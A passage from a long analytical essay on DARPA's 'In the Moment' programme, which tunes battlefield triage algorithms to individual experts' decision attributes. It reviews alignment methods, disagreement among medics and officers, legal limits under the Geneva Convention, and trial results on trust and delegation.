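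Newer or larger models were not clearly better at following a simple instruction. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested four more recent models on the original scenarios, and they averaged between 66 and 75 per cent when they gave one answer without voting. Kaleido, a specialised model that judges whether an action supports or opposes a given value, reached 83 per cent, but it scored 50 per cent on fairness, which is what an algorithm would get by ignoring the target. The set had only three scenarios on following protocol, each tested with a high and a low target, so a single answer changed that score by 17 points.

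In one of their examples, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the model treats the thief first. When told to value moral desert, meaning that good conduct earns better treatment, it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit". The technique worked as its designers intended, but an army could hardly use this attribute without legal advice.

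### Several attributes at once

Experts have more than one tendency, and an instruction that describes six of them at once is hard for a language model to follow. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model only to rate the options rather than choose one, and a program makes the choice by arithmetic. The method, few-shot comparative regression, works on one attribute at a time. The model receives the scenario, all the options, a definition of the attribute and five similar scenarios with their correct ratings. It writes a short reason for each option and then rates it from 0 to 1. The program treats each option's ratings as a point in space and picks the option closest to the target.

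When the medic must choose which soldier gets the blood, the model might rate treating the first soldier 0.9 for saving the most lives and 0.2 for avoiding risk, and treating the second 0.6 and 0.9 on the same two measures. If the first surgeon's target is 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.1 from the first option and about 0.67 from the second, so the first soldier gets the blood. If her colleague's target is 0.5 and 0.9, the distances are about 0.81 and 0.1, so the second soldier gets it. Because the ratings are the same for both surgeons, a medical unit could change commanders without running the model again, and an inspector could see whether a bad choice came from a wrong rating or from the target.

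This separation also made testing easier. One of the two data sets had six attributes with seven levels each, or 117,649 possible targets, and the researchers could check every one against stored ratings. One set contained chatbot answers to moral questions from an internet forum, and the other contained chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as correctness and length. Neither set was about triage.

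With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method chose correctly 59 per cent of the time on the moral questions and 68 per cent on the quality ratings, where random choice would get roughly half. Putting the whole target into an instruction, as in the 2024 work, gave 55 and 57 per cent with the same model. The new method was also less biased towards high targets but slower, because it needs a separate long prompt for every attribute. The much higher figures from the 2024 triage scenarios came from matching one attribute at an extreme, with options written to make the contrast clear.

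Picking the option nearest to an expert's profile can select a worse option even when the ratings are accurate. Suppose a surgeon's measured preference for saving the most lives is 0.7, and two options are identical except that one saves more lives. The model rates that one 1.0 and the other 0.7. The rule picks the option that saves fewer lives because it exactly matches her profile, though no surgeon would choose it. She scored 0.7 because she sometimes accepted fewer expected survivors to gain something else, but here she would gain nothing else. Engineers could remove options that are worse in one respect and better in none before measuring distances, but they would have to know which attributes people want more of. Adams and colleagues also gave every attribute equal weight and left unequal weights to future work, although a surgeon may care much more about one attribute than another.

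### Learning from past cases

The other main method, case-based reasoning, looks up similar past decisions. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, rebuilt a system that the programme had first used for triage. Before use, the system analyses the possible actions in a set of known decisions, partly by simulating what might happen next and partly by estimating hidden facts from visible ones. It then stores each decision with the attribute level it expressed, and learns which features matter most when judging whether two cases are alike.

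For a new case, the system lists the possible actions and finds the stored decisions most similar to each. Suppose the three nearest matches for giving blood to the first soldier came from people with risk aversions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and those for the second soldier from people with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the system weights its matches equally, it estimates a risk aversion of 0.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. For a surgeon at 0.6, it picks the second action, whose estimate is closer. This last step is the same as in the method of Adams and colleagues and has the same flaw, but the estimates come from recorded choices instead of a language model's assessment of the scene.

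Mainali and colleagues compared the case-based system with GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the voting scheme from the 2024 work. The task was to choose health insurance plans for three invented people, one who avoided risk, one who welcomed it and one in between. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 89.2 per cent for both the case-based system and GPT-4 and 89.5 for GPT-5. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme people but noticeably worse for the moderate one, for whom the case-based system did better. The researchers suspect that language is the cause, because a risk tolerance of 0.5 is difficult to describe without borrowing words from the descriptions of 0 and 1. The case-based system uses a number instead, so it could aim at 0.4 or 0.6 just as easily.

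This matters because most experts are probably not at an extreme. But case-based reasoning needs a lot of data. The system learned from 5,000 examples, whereas the language models needed none. A panel of three to five doctors answering a few hundred questions each could supply perhaps 1,000 or 2,000. The cases need not all come from the surgeon the system is meant to follow, since her own profile only sets the target, but someone would still have to collect them and assign an attribute level to each. In the insurance study, a neural network assigned the levels using an artificial data set, so the 89 per cent measures agreement with a formula for risk tolerance rather than with real people's choices.

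### Do the traits carry over to an emergency?

All these methods assume that a person has a stable tendency that shows in their answers to written questions and persists in an emergency. Cohn and colleagues make this a founding principle, describing attributes as stable traits and arguing that behaviour can change without the trait changing. For example, a medic who wants to save the most lives might start with the casualties who have the best odds, then turn to the critical ones once enough people are safe.

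That is a reasonable account of one medic, but it makes the principle hard to test, because the same stable trait can explain both why she keeps choosing the casualties with the best odds and why she switches to the critical ones in a new situation. To make a real prediction, researchers would have to say beforehand at what point she will switch. DARPA was more cautious and warned algorithm teams that attributes "may change across scenarios".

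The published evidence shows that people differ, but the method also needs those differences to be stable. In the team's first study, ten medical professionals and laypeople answered triage questions, and their answers fell into clusters. Those clusters could reflect lasting values or just how each person read the scenarios at the time. The trial with 32 participants used both text and virtual reality, but the researchers don't report whether each person had the same profile in both. They leave changes over time and tests in live operations to future work.

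One of their fixes also made the questions less like an emergency. Participants in the trial had often been too unsure of the casualties' condition to apply any consistent strategy, so the next study provided a standard injury-severity score for each patient. This probably made the profiles less noisy, because everyone was responding to the same facts. A medic treating two bleeding soldiers in the dark has to guess how badly each is hurt, and how she guesses may affect her choice as much as her values do.

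DARPA saw this risk and asked for probes with psychological fidelity, which means they should put people through the same mental processes and stresses as the real decision, for example by limiting their time. Researchers could use existing tools to test whether a probe achieves this. They could give the same medics the same kinds of probes twice, some months apart, and then again during an exhausting field exercise. If each medic's profiles are much closer to each other than to her colleagues' profiles, the trait is stable enough to copy. If a medic picks option A in 80 per cent of written probes but only 50 per cent in the exercise, she differs from herself by 0.073 bits, as much as the medic in the earlier example differed from an algorithm that chose at random. An algorithm that perfectly copied her written answers would then not match her decisions in the field well, and someone would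 have to decide which set of decisions the army wanted it to copy.

DARPA excluded sensing and perception from the research and supplied each scene to the algorithms as computer-readable data, with separate tests for incomplete information. On a battlefield, the tablet would rely on its sensors or on whatever the medic had time to enter. If those inputs were wrong, the algorithm could assign the blood to the man the surgeon would have passed over, even if it modeled her judgment perfectly.

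## Whose judgment should the algorithm follow when commanders disagree?

Experts who read the same case often give very different answers, so two armies that copy different experts can end up with very different algorithms. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) asked 34 Swedish ambulance nurses to sort 30 written cases into four levels of urgency. The nurses agreed fully on three cases, and in nine others their answers ranged from the lowest level to the highest.

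The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Alpha was 0.60, and values below 0.67 usually count as poor. It fell to 0.47 when the researchers reduced the question to whether a patient was urgent. Seniority doesn't explain the differences, because experienced nurses did not rate patients as more or less urgent than newer nurses did.

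Military officers also disagree about strikes. The law of war forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage, but it sets no number. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) asked 234 American and Israeli officers how many civilian deaths would be justified in an attack on an enemy headquarters, and how many in an attack on a fairly small air base. Almost all the officers considered both legitimate targets. Among the 99 who named a maximum for the headquarters, the median was 50 deaths, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30 to 200. For the air base, the median was also 50, and the middle half ran from 20 to 100.

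If a strike on the headquarters would probably kill 100 civilians, at least half of those 99 officers would forbid it and at least a quarter would allow it. Combat experience made no real difference to the answers, but American officers tended to accept more deaths than Israeli officers and disagreed more among themselves.

Experts can even disagree about what sort of problem they face. ShadowBox Training's *Expert Rationale* (2022) covers an exercise about securing a town while a hostile news crew is embedded with the force. The experts were "decidedly split", and most but not all of them treated it as a purely tactical problem.

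### Facts, values and inconsistency

People given the same case can disagree because they believe different things about it, want different things, or are inconsistent and would answer differently on another day. An algorithm can reduce disagreement about facts and remove inconsistency, but it can settle a disagreement about values only by choosing a side.

Some of the Swedish nurses' disagreement was factual. They had to judge from a short description how well each patient could move, and in four cases they judged this differently, so some rated the patient urgent and others did not. Software can help with such questions by estimating a patient's risk from the records of earlier patients.

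Expert judgment can also fill gaps in those records. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, built a model that learns from experts' past decisions where those are consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. On calls to a child-abuse hotline, it was better at identifying some high-risk cases that the recorded outcomes didn't fully capture. But the method can't help when experts disagree over values, because it then relies on outcomes, which don't settle the disagreement.

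*Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* reports that senior medical students and junior doctors gave exactly the same answer as before only 74 per cent of the time. Two trainees with identical views would therefore still disagree in about a quarter of cases. If commanders were equally inconsistent, disagreement between two of them at that rate would not be evidence that their values differed. Software that always gives the same output for the same input removes this inconsistency, but it also repeats its mistakes.

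The officers probably disagreed about civilian deaths for several reasons. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to Statman and colleagues, attributed the disagreement to a vague rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. Better intelligence might bring the estimates closer together, but it wouldn't change the intuitions. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of Statman's colleagues, says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can state how many civilian deaths a given military value is worth. He and his colleagues had hoped that experts could.

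An army could separate the three kinds of disagreement by experiment. It could measure inconsistency by retesting officers, as with the medics' probes. It could then remove most differences over facts by giving every officer the same estimates of casualties and military gain. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about values.

Without that step, an effort to make commanders more consistent can end up choosing between their values. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call variation in judgment "noise". According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, their term covers both a radiologist who reads the same scan differently on different days and judges who differ in how severely they sentence. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only *unwanted* variation counts as noise, and gave the example of two doctors with different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be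 wrong. Neither surgeon in the blood example has made a mistake, so removing the difference between them would mean choosing one surgeon's values over the other's.

### The commander, the panel, the institution and the casualties

DARPA's Matt Turek told Proto (2022) that "subject matter experts are going to disagree", so which people the algorithm should copy became a research question. Research can show how the candidates differ, but the choice also depends on who has the authority to decide.

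The officer in command already has the authority to decide. *So How Do We Assess Proportionality?* (Opinio Juris, 2015) quotes Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, who objected to judging strikes by public opinion and wrote that commanders "bear the moral, strategic, tactical and legal consequences" of their decisions. An officer who must answer for a decision has a reason to make it carefully, and she knows the mission. But a casualty's chances then depend on who is on duty. In the blood example, the first soldier has a 40 per cent chance of survival if one surgeon tuned the medic's tablet, and no chance if the other did.

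A change of commander can also change which software works best, so an army that bought the best algorithm for one commander might find that it suits the next one badly. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024), a clinician, used his own triage choices as the standard for comparing three language models. Small changes to that standard, such as always putting patients with eye pain first, greatly changed how the models ranked.

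A panel's majority depends less on any one person. If the question is factual and the members make independent mistakes, a majority is also more accurate. Three officers who are each right 80 per cent of the time will be right about 90 per cent of the time by majority vote. This advantage disappears when they disagree about values, because there is no agreed right answer. The result then depends on who sits on the panel. Two cautious officers and one bold one produce a cautious algorithm, and replacing one of the cautious officers with a bold one can reverse that. Even unanimity can be weak evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias.

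Averaging the panel's answers can produce absurd results, although it seems fairer because everyone's view counts. The officers' median for the headquarters was 50 civilian deaths, but their mean was 11,448. One answer of a million among the 99 would account for most of that mean. The mean for the air base was 30,888, so an algorithm that used means would allow nearly three times as many deaths there as at the headquarters, even though the headquarters was the more important target and the officers tended to allow more deaths for it. A median avoids this problem because one extreme answer hardly moves it.

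No method of averaging the surgeons' preferences can split a single unit of blood between two soldiers. Suppose the tablet's target is halfway between the two surgeons' profiles from the earlier example, at 0.7 for saving the most lives and 0.6 for avoiding risk. That point is about 0.45 from the option of treating the first soldier and about 0.32 from the option of treating the second, so the second soldier gets all the blood, as one surgeon wanted. In other cases the midpoint would lead to her colleague's choice, but neither surgeon would have agreed to that division of the cases.

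The institution could instead write a policy for the algorithm to follow. Lawyers can check a policy in advance, and two casualties in the same condition get the same treatment whoever is in charge. *Proportionality in military force* argues that low-ranking soldiers generally can't be legally expected to weigh civilian harm fully while making tactical decisions in battle, which is a reason to settle more of the question beforehand. But the policy would be hard to write. American and Israeli officers already learn the same rule on civilian harm, and their answers show that the rule settles little.

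Kremnitzer suggested giving the rule more content through mock trials and by bringing together experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. Such a group might agree on worked examples even if it couldn't agree on a number. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Daniel Statman consider a simpler policy of holding fire when in doubt, perhaps with an exception when a state's survival is at stake. They accept that holding fire can also do moral harm, for example by leaving civilians exposed to an enemy attack.

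The casualties have the most to lose. Before a deployment, soldiers don't know which of them will be wounded, so they could choose a rule without knowing whom it would favour. A soldier who is equally likely to be either casualty in the blood example has a 45 per cent chance of survival if the tablet maximises expected survivors, and 40 per cent if it tries to avoid losing both men. If she cares only about her own survival, she should choose the first rule. Members of a close unit might still prefer the rule that is more likely to save at least one of them.

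Civilians can have clear preferences about triage too. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of 763 people in Britain, a large majority usually chose to treat the patient with the better odds, but about half would toss a coin when the odds were 51 and 49 per cent. But the doctors interviewed for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* all said that, although patients normally have the final say about their care, medical professionals must have it in triage.

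Civilians near a target are in a worse position than soldiers choosing a rule for their own unit, because the officers who plan the strike don't share the risk. Blank, Corn and Jensen argued in Just Security that few survey respondents would understand the information behind a commander's decision. Janina Dill, whose survey they criticised, defended asking civilians in her own Just Security article, *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. Kremnitzer proposes a test that needs no survey, in which officers would ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would regard as justified if the enemy attacked a target of similar value.

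A sensible arrangement would divide the decision among these candidates. The survival odds should come from records of past patients, even if the commander's hunch differs. The institution should decide which considerations count and set limits on their weights, after hearing from the soldiers who will live under the rules. The commander can then choose the weights within those limits, since she knows the mission and answers for the result. What happens to casualties would still depend partly on which commander was on duty, but less than if each commander could adjust the tablet freely.

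### Three officers vote on a strike

A panel can contradict itself even when its members agree on the rule. Suppose three officers accept that they may strike only if the target is valuable and no civilians are near it.

| | Is the target valuable? | Is the area clear of civilians? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
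| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the strike that follows from them. The software attacks if it takes a vote on each condition and then applies the rule, but holds fire if it takes a vote on the strike itself. The officers' beliefs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the voting method.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can accept every consistent set of opinions, count every officer equally, treat every question the same way and always produce answers that are complete and consistent. An army therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. It could let the votes on the conditions for a strike override the vote on the strike itself, or the reverse. It could also let one officer decide, or require unanimity and accept that the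 panel will sometimes have no answer.

Whether officers vote on each condition or on the strike itself affects who is killed. Suppose each officer judges each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time and all their mistakes are independent. When the target is valuable and the area is clear, voting on the conditions leads to a strike 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the strike does so 70 per cent of the time. When the target is valuable but civilians are near, voting on the conditions wrongly leads to a strike 9 per cent of the time, and voting on the strike does so 7 per cent of the time.

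A force that worries most about losing a brief opportunity would have its officers vote on the conditions for a strike. One that worries most about civilians could set a stricter rule than a vote on the strike itself, requiring all three officers to agree that the area is clear. That rule would cut wrongful strikes to below 1 per cent, but the force would miss more than half of the permissible strikes.

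Engineers can make this choice by accident. Software that combines a panel's views on each consideration and then calculates a decision works like a vote on the conditions for a strike, while software that learns only from the officers' final choices works like a vote on the strike itself. Two contractors could therefore study the same panel and deliver algorithms that produce different decisions about whether to fire.

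### Disagreements that the law has already settled

Two of the attributes in the In the Moment trials, merit focus and affiliation focus, concern matters that an army may not leave to its medics' preferences. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, defines merit focus as how much someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and affiliation focus as how much someone ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own unit.

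British trials in October 2025 used both attributes. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that triage decisions with no "correct" answer can involve choosing between an injured attacker and a victim, or favouring someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable.

The law settles this question for the treatment of wounded soldiers. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and it protects wounded enemies as well as a medic's own side. A medic may not treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded prisoner on the grounds that the prisoner started the fight or wears another uniform. Medics might well disagree about this, but they must still follow the rule.

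The article allows the two surgeons to disagree about the blood, because both base their choice on the casualties' chances of survival. It is harder to reconcile with the Marine Corps principle of returning people to duty quickly if a medic uses that principle to treat a lightly wounded soldier before a dying one. The article is also harder to apply when injuries are comparable, because medical urgency then doesn't determine who goes first. But a medic who chooses by unit still gives priority for a non-medical reason, whereas a coin toss would favour neither unit.

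Medics face pressure to choose patients by group. In *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, a doctor providing medical aid to local people recalls having 25 consultation coupons for a crowd of several hundred. A nurse insisted that local soldiers should come first, while 30 children were dying.

One good defence of measuring bias in the trials is that measuring a bias does not endorse it. An army that wants its medics to follow Article 12 needs to know how often they are tempted not to, and an unlawful choice in a simulation harms no patient. The scores could show which medics need more training, or help engineers test whether an algorithm has picked up the same bias.

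But In the Moment also matches algorithms to the people it measures. McVay and colleagues set targets from real participants' scores on four attributes together, including merit and affiliation focus, and report that an algorithm tuned to those targets matched them better than an untuned one. They list emergency back-up for medics as a possible military use. If the army fielded such a system without changing the targets, the army would be acting on the bias, whatever the researchers intended.

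Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for affiliation focus and 0.8 for treating the most urgent patient. Treating a comrade with moderate wounds rates 0.9 for affiliation and 0.4 for urgency, while treating a badly wounded prisoner rates 0.1 for affiliation and 0.9 for urgency. If the algorithm picks the option nearest to the medic's profile, it picks the comrade, whose distance is about 0.41, over the prisoner, whose distance is about 0.71. If engineers remove only affiliation, the distances become 0.4 for the comrade and 0.1 for the prisoner, and the algorithm picks the prisoner.

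Removing the attribute is therefore easy, but it conflicts with how the programme measures success. Here the lawful choice matches the medic's own less closely, so an algorithm that followed Article 12 would score lower on alignment than one that copied her bias. McVay and colleagues also found that participants trusted an algorithm more when its choices were closer to their own, so a biased medic might prefer the unlawful version. Someone other than the medic would have to exclude merit and affiliation from both the target and the score before anyone tuned the tablet.

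## Will soldiers delegate to such an algorithm, and what does that prove?

In simulations, military medics prefer an algorithm that decides roughly as they do to one that doesn't. This is the main result of the In the Moment trials so far, but the most striking figure comes from medics who had to choose between two algorithms and could not make the decision themselves.

DARPA defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. The definition comes from research on organisations, in which trusting someone means accepting the risk of what they might do, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Turek (2024) writes in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that AI researchers often base trust on technical performance, such as error rates, while the programme looks at human characteristics such as risk tolerance and rule following. DARPA wanted to use the alignment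 score, instead of an error rate, to predict how much people would trust an algorithm.

DARPA therefore set a target for the alignment score itself, in addition to its target for how often triage staff should prefer the aligned algorithm to an unaligned baseline. The intraclass correlation between alignment scores and people's trust ratings should be 0.3 in Phase 1 and 0.5 in Phase 2. This statistic measures how closely two sets of scores agree, and 1 is perfect agreement.

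### The early trials

The first structured test, a dry run, found no significant link between alignment and trust. The 32 medical staff whom Cohn and colleagues had profiled reviewed the choices of anonymous decision-makers, rated how much they trusted each one and said how willing they were to delegate similar decisions to it. The researchers had tuned the algorithms to between 14 and 16 targets, so some resembled a given participant and others did not. Participants did not reliably give higher ratings to the algorithms that resembled them, whether the attribute was saving the most lives or favouring patients with a better expected quality of life.

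In the next study, which included injury-severity scores, the researchers also showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected. Alignment on saving the most lives now predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for alignment on quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Those results became significant only when the researchers rescored the study with the method they had devised after seeing the data.

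The rescored result therefore needs to be checked in a new trial. The next American trial with published figures measured different attributes, so it could not check the result.

The programme also funded a simpler pilot study with 263 civilians without medical training, mostly recruited through Reddit. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked each person to make four triage choices, then showed them what a simulated decision-maker did in similar cases. Some participants always saw an explanation of its choice, some could open one with a button, and some got none. In the group with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker's choice matched the participant's. For example, if half of these people would trust a decision-maker that disagreed with them, about 65 per cent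 would trust one that agreed.

Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but their estimates suggest that any effect may be smaller for those people. Among people who disagreed with the decision-maker, the odds of higher trust with no explanation were 0.64 times the odds with the button. Among those who agreed, they were about 0.90 times. Neither the reduction among those who disagreed nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

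According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the company's aligned algorithms also earned higher trust ratings than baseline models in Phase 1. But Kitware built those algorithms, and its account gives no figures for the ratings.

### Sixty-four military medics

The later trial had more participants, most of them plausible users of the medic's tablet. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, including 52 combat medics, and analysed the results of 64. Besides merit and affiliation focus, they measured how much participants put their own safety first when in danger, and whether participants would leave a patient to search for more casualties.

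The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then picked the available alignment targets that matched them most and least closely. Participants reviewed decisions by algorithms tuned to their two targets and by a baseline algorithm, and rated their trust in each algorithm. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the algorithms matched a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Squaring these figures shows that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the aligned algorithm or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

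Both results can be true because people use rating scales differently. Suppose five medics rate their trust in the baseline algorithm 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and each rates the aligned algorithm one point higher. All five would choose the aligned algorithm, yet the correlation between alignment and trust across the ten ratings is only 0.17, because ratings vary far more between medics than between algorithms. Medics can therefore choose between two similar algorithms based on alignment, even though alignment is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular medic will trust either of them.

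An army needs that prediction, because the alignment score was supposed to show in advance whether people would trust a system. The 85 per cent equals the Phase 2 target for preference, but the correlation probably falls short of the target for trust. McVay and colleagues report r, which is normally an ordinary correlation. An intraclass correlation between one score and one rating can't be higher than the ordinary correlation, because differences in spread also lower it. If r has its usual meaning, the intraclass correlation is at most 0.23, which is below even the Phase 1 target of 0.3. DARPA called its targets preliminary and let the evaluation team propose other measures, so this shortfall does not mean the programme failed by its own rules.

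A correlation this weak may also explain why the dry run didn't detect an effect. With a true correlation of 0.22 and only one rating from each of the 32 participants, the dry run would have had less than a 1 in 4 chance of detecting it. Participants gave several ratings each, which improves those odds somewhat, but the dry run is still poor evidence that alignment has no effect.

McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted some of what participants did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and their decisions about evacuation. This is some evidence that the measured tendencies carry over beyond written questions, but the researchers do not give effect sizes, and virtual reality does not reproduce exhaustion or real danger.

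*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a peer-reviewed article, appeared online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025. Its title is the programme's central claim. "Predicts" is a statistical term here, and a correlation of only 0.2 can justify it if the sample is large enough.

### The British trial

In the same month, British medics took part in a version of the experiment at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The attributes included quality of life and the number of lives saved, so this trial could test the American result that had depended on rescoring. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, measured the participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities matched or conflicted with the participant's.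 Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate, and they learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

Dstl's question is closer to the real decision than a choice between two algorithms, because participants could refuse to delegate at all. But the comparison also favours the aligned AI, since a medic who refuses to delegate to someone with conflicting priorities might still accept someone with ordinary priorities that differ slightly from her own. In its March 2026 announcement, Dstl described the design and said the findings would guide further research, but gave no results.

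### What the 85 per cent does not measure

The 85 per cent figure shows how often participants preferred the aligned algorithm to the baseline, so it would be the same if they disliked both. Suppose a medic would rate her own judgment 9 out of 10, a trusted colleague's 8, the aligned algorithm's 4 and the baseline's 3. She would pick the aligned algorithm every time if she had to choose between the two, but she would never delegate to either if she could choose freely. DARPA's original design included decisions by an experienced human as a control, which would have shown whether people preferred human or algorithmic choices.

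People do opt out when they can. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave each of 121 British and American adults three AI advisers. One matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, one only in its recommendation, and one only in its reasons. Participants saw the advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children, and then chose which, if any, to use for new tasks. They chose no adviser 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult it, but 38 per cent of the time when it would act for them.

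If military medics opted out at that rate and the rest of their choices split as before, the aligned algorithm would get 53 per cent of the decisions instead of 85. The real share could be much higher or lower. The opt-out rate comes from civilians thinking about promotions, who have plenty of time, and a medic with nine casualties may welcome any help.

People also seem to want different things from an adviser and from a substitute. When Park and colleagues asked participants whom they would consult about the dilemmas, the most popular adviser, with 40 per cent of choices, argued from their values but recommended the opposite course. For the new tasks, preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and their course. The researchers inferred from a questionnaire which course each person's values favoured, so some participants may have wanted the "opposite" one. Still,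 if medics are similar, they might be more welcoming of a tablet that only gives advice if it sometimes disagreed with them, and a preference measured for one role might not hold for the other.

The baseline may have made the aligned algorithm look better too. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline algorithms was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores. That shows the tuning had a large effect, but it also suggests the baseline may have decided differently from most participants. Some of the 85 per cent could then reflect a preference for human-looking decisions over odd ones, regardless of whom the algorithm was tuned to. A stricter test would offer each medic one algorithm tuned to her and another tuned to a colleague in the same unit. If she had no clear preference, the army could tune one algorithm for the whole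 unit instead of profiling everyone.

As DARPA had planned, Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a human or an AI had made the decisions. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of alignment, because opinions about AI would otherwise affect the ratings. But a medic who carries the tablet will know that the decisions come from an AI. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, including military ones, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. So it isn't clear whether knowing that an AI made the decisions would raise or lower the 85 per cent figure.

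The stakes were simulated, and in the studies by Cohn and colleagues participants saw the decisions but not what happened to the patients. On deployment, a medic would soon learn if a patient the tablet had passed over died. She might stop using the tablet after one such death, even if she would have made the same decision, or she might keep using it after a series of bad decisions because each one looked reasonable. Smith and colleagues call for trials in military exercises or emergency drills, and for long-term studies of how trust changes, including after the AI makes mistakes.

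### Trust and trustworthiness

People can trust an algorithm that makes bad decisions, so their trust doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Cohn and colleagues blur this distinction by using the alignment score as their measure of trustworthiness. By that measure, an algorithm that perfectly copied an incompetent medic's decisions would be perfectly trustworthy to her.

Suppose all doctors agree on the correct treatment for each of 100 casualties, and a medic triaging them chooses it for 80. One algorithm copies all her choices, so it also gets 80 right. Another gets 95 right, and its 5 mistakes are in cases she got right. The better algorithm agrees with her in only 75 cases, because they differ on the 20 she got wrong and the 5 it got wrong. If she trusts the algorithm that agrees with her more often, she will choose the copy, and 15 more casualties will get the wrong treatment than with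 the better algorithm.

The programme replies that alignment is meant to be added to competence. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers", and DARPA planned to draw the experts from people already trusted with critical decisions. It also planned to give the algorithms a common set of documents on medicine, policy and procedure. If two algorithms use the same medical knowledge, a soldier can reasonably prefer the one whose choices reflect priorities similar to their own. A surgeon might choose between two equally skilled deputies in the same way.

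This is a good reply about the aim, but the trials could not test whether medics would notice a lack of competence, because the choice between aligned and baseline algorithms was designed to isolate differences in priorities. An army buying a system would have to compare products that differ in both medical skill and priorities, and its medics might assume that an algorithm is skilled because it shares their priorities.

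The profile itself can also introduce errors. Suppose the surgeon allocating the unit of blood wants to save as many people as possible, but wrongly believes that the first soldier has only a 25 per cent chance of surviving with it, rather than 40 per cent. She gives it to the second soldier because, on her estimate, that produces more expected survivors. An engineer who assumed she knew the true odds would record her as averse to risk. The tablet would then give the blood to the second soldier in similar cases, even with the correct odds, because the engineer had recorded her medical mistake as one of her values. Stating the odds in every probe would prevent this error, provided the surgeon believed them.

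Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority if a medic strongly favours quality of life. They want aligned systems to complement official doctrine rather than override it.

DARPA's idea of giving novices an algorithm modelled on experts has a further problem. The tablet is most useful to a novice when it decides differently from her, because when they agree she would have made the same choice anyway. But the trials suggest that people trust an algorithm more when its decisions resemble their own. An inexperienced medic might therefore trust the tablet least when an expert would overrule her. The 85 per cent figure does not measure whether novices would trust an algorithm modelled on experts, because the aligned algorithm in that comparison followed the participant.

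High trust can itself be harmful. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) presents research in which people trusted AI too much when making grave decisions, and argues that AI aligned with people will often have to estimate and counteract this tendency. A developer paid to raise delegation from 60 to 85 per cent has the opposite incentive, unless the contract also pays for users trusting the algorithm less when it is wrong.

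Even a perfect match in priorities would not settle whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proposes a framework that weighs an AI's values against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. Delegating every kind of problem would require almost perfect alignment and complete confidence in the AI's beliefs. If a tablet shares the surgeon's priorities but has no information about the helicopters, she might sensibly let it allocate blood but not choose which patients to evacuate.

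### A trial that could settle more

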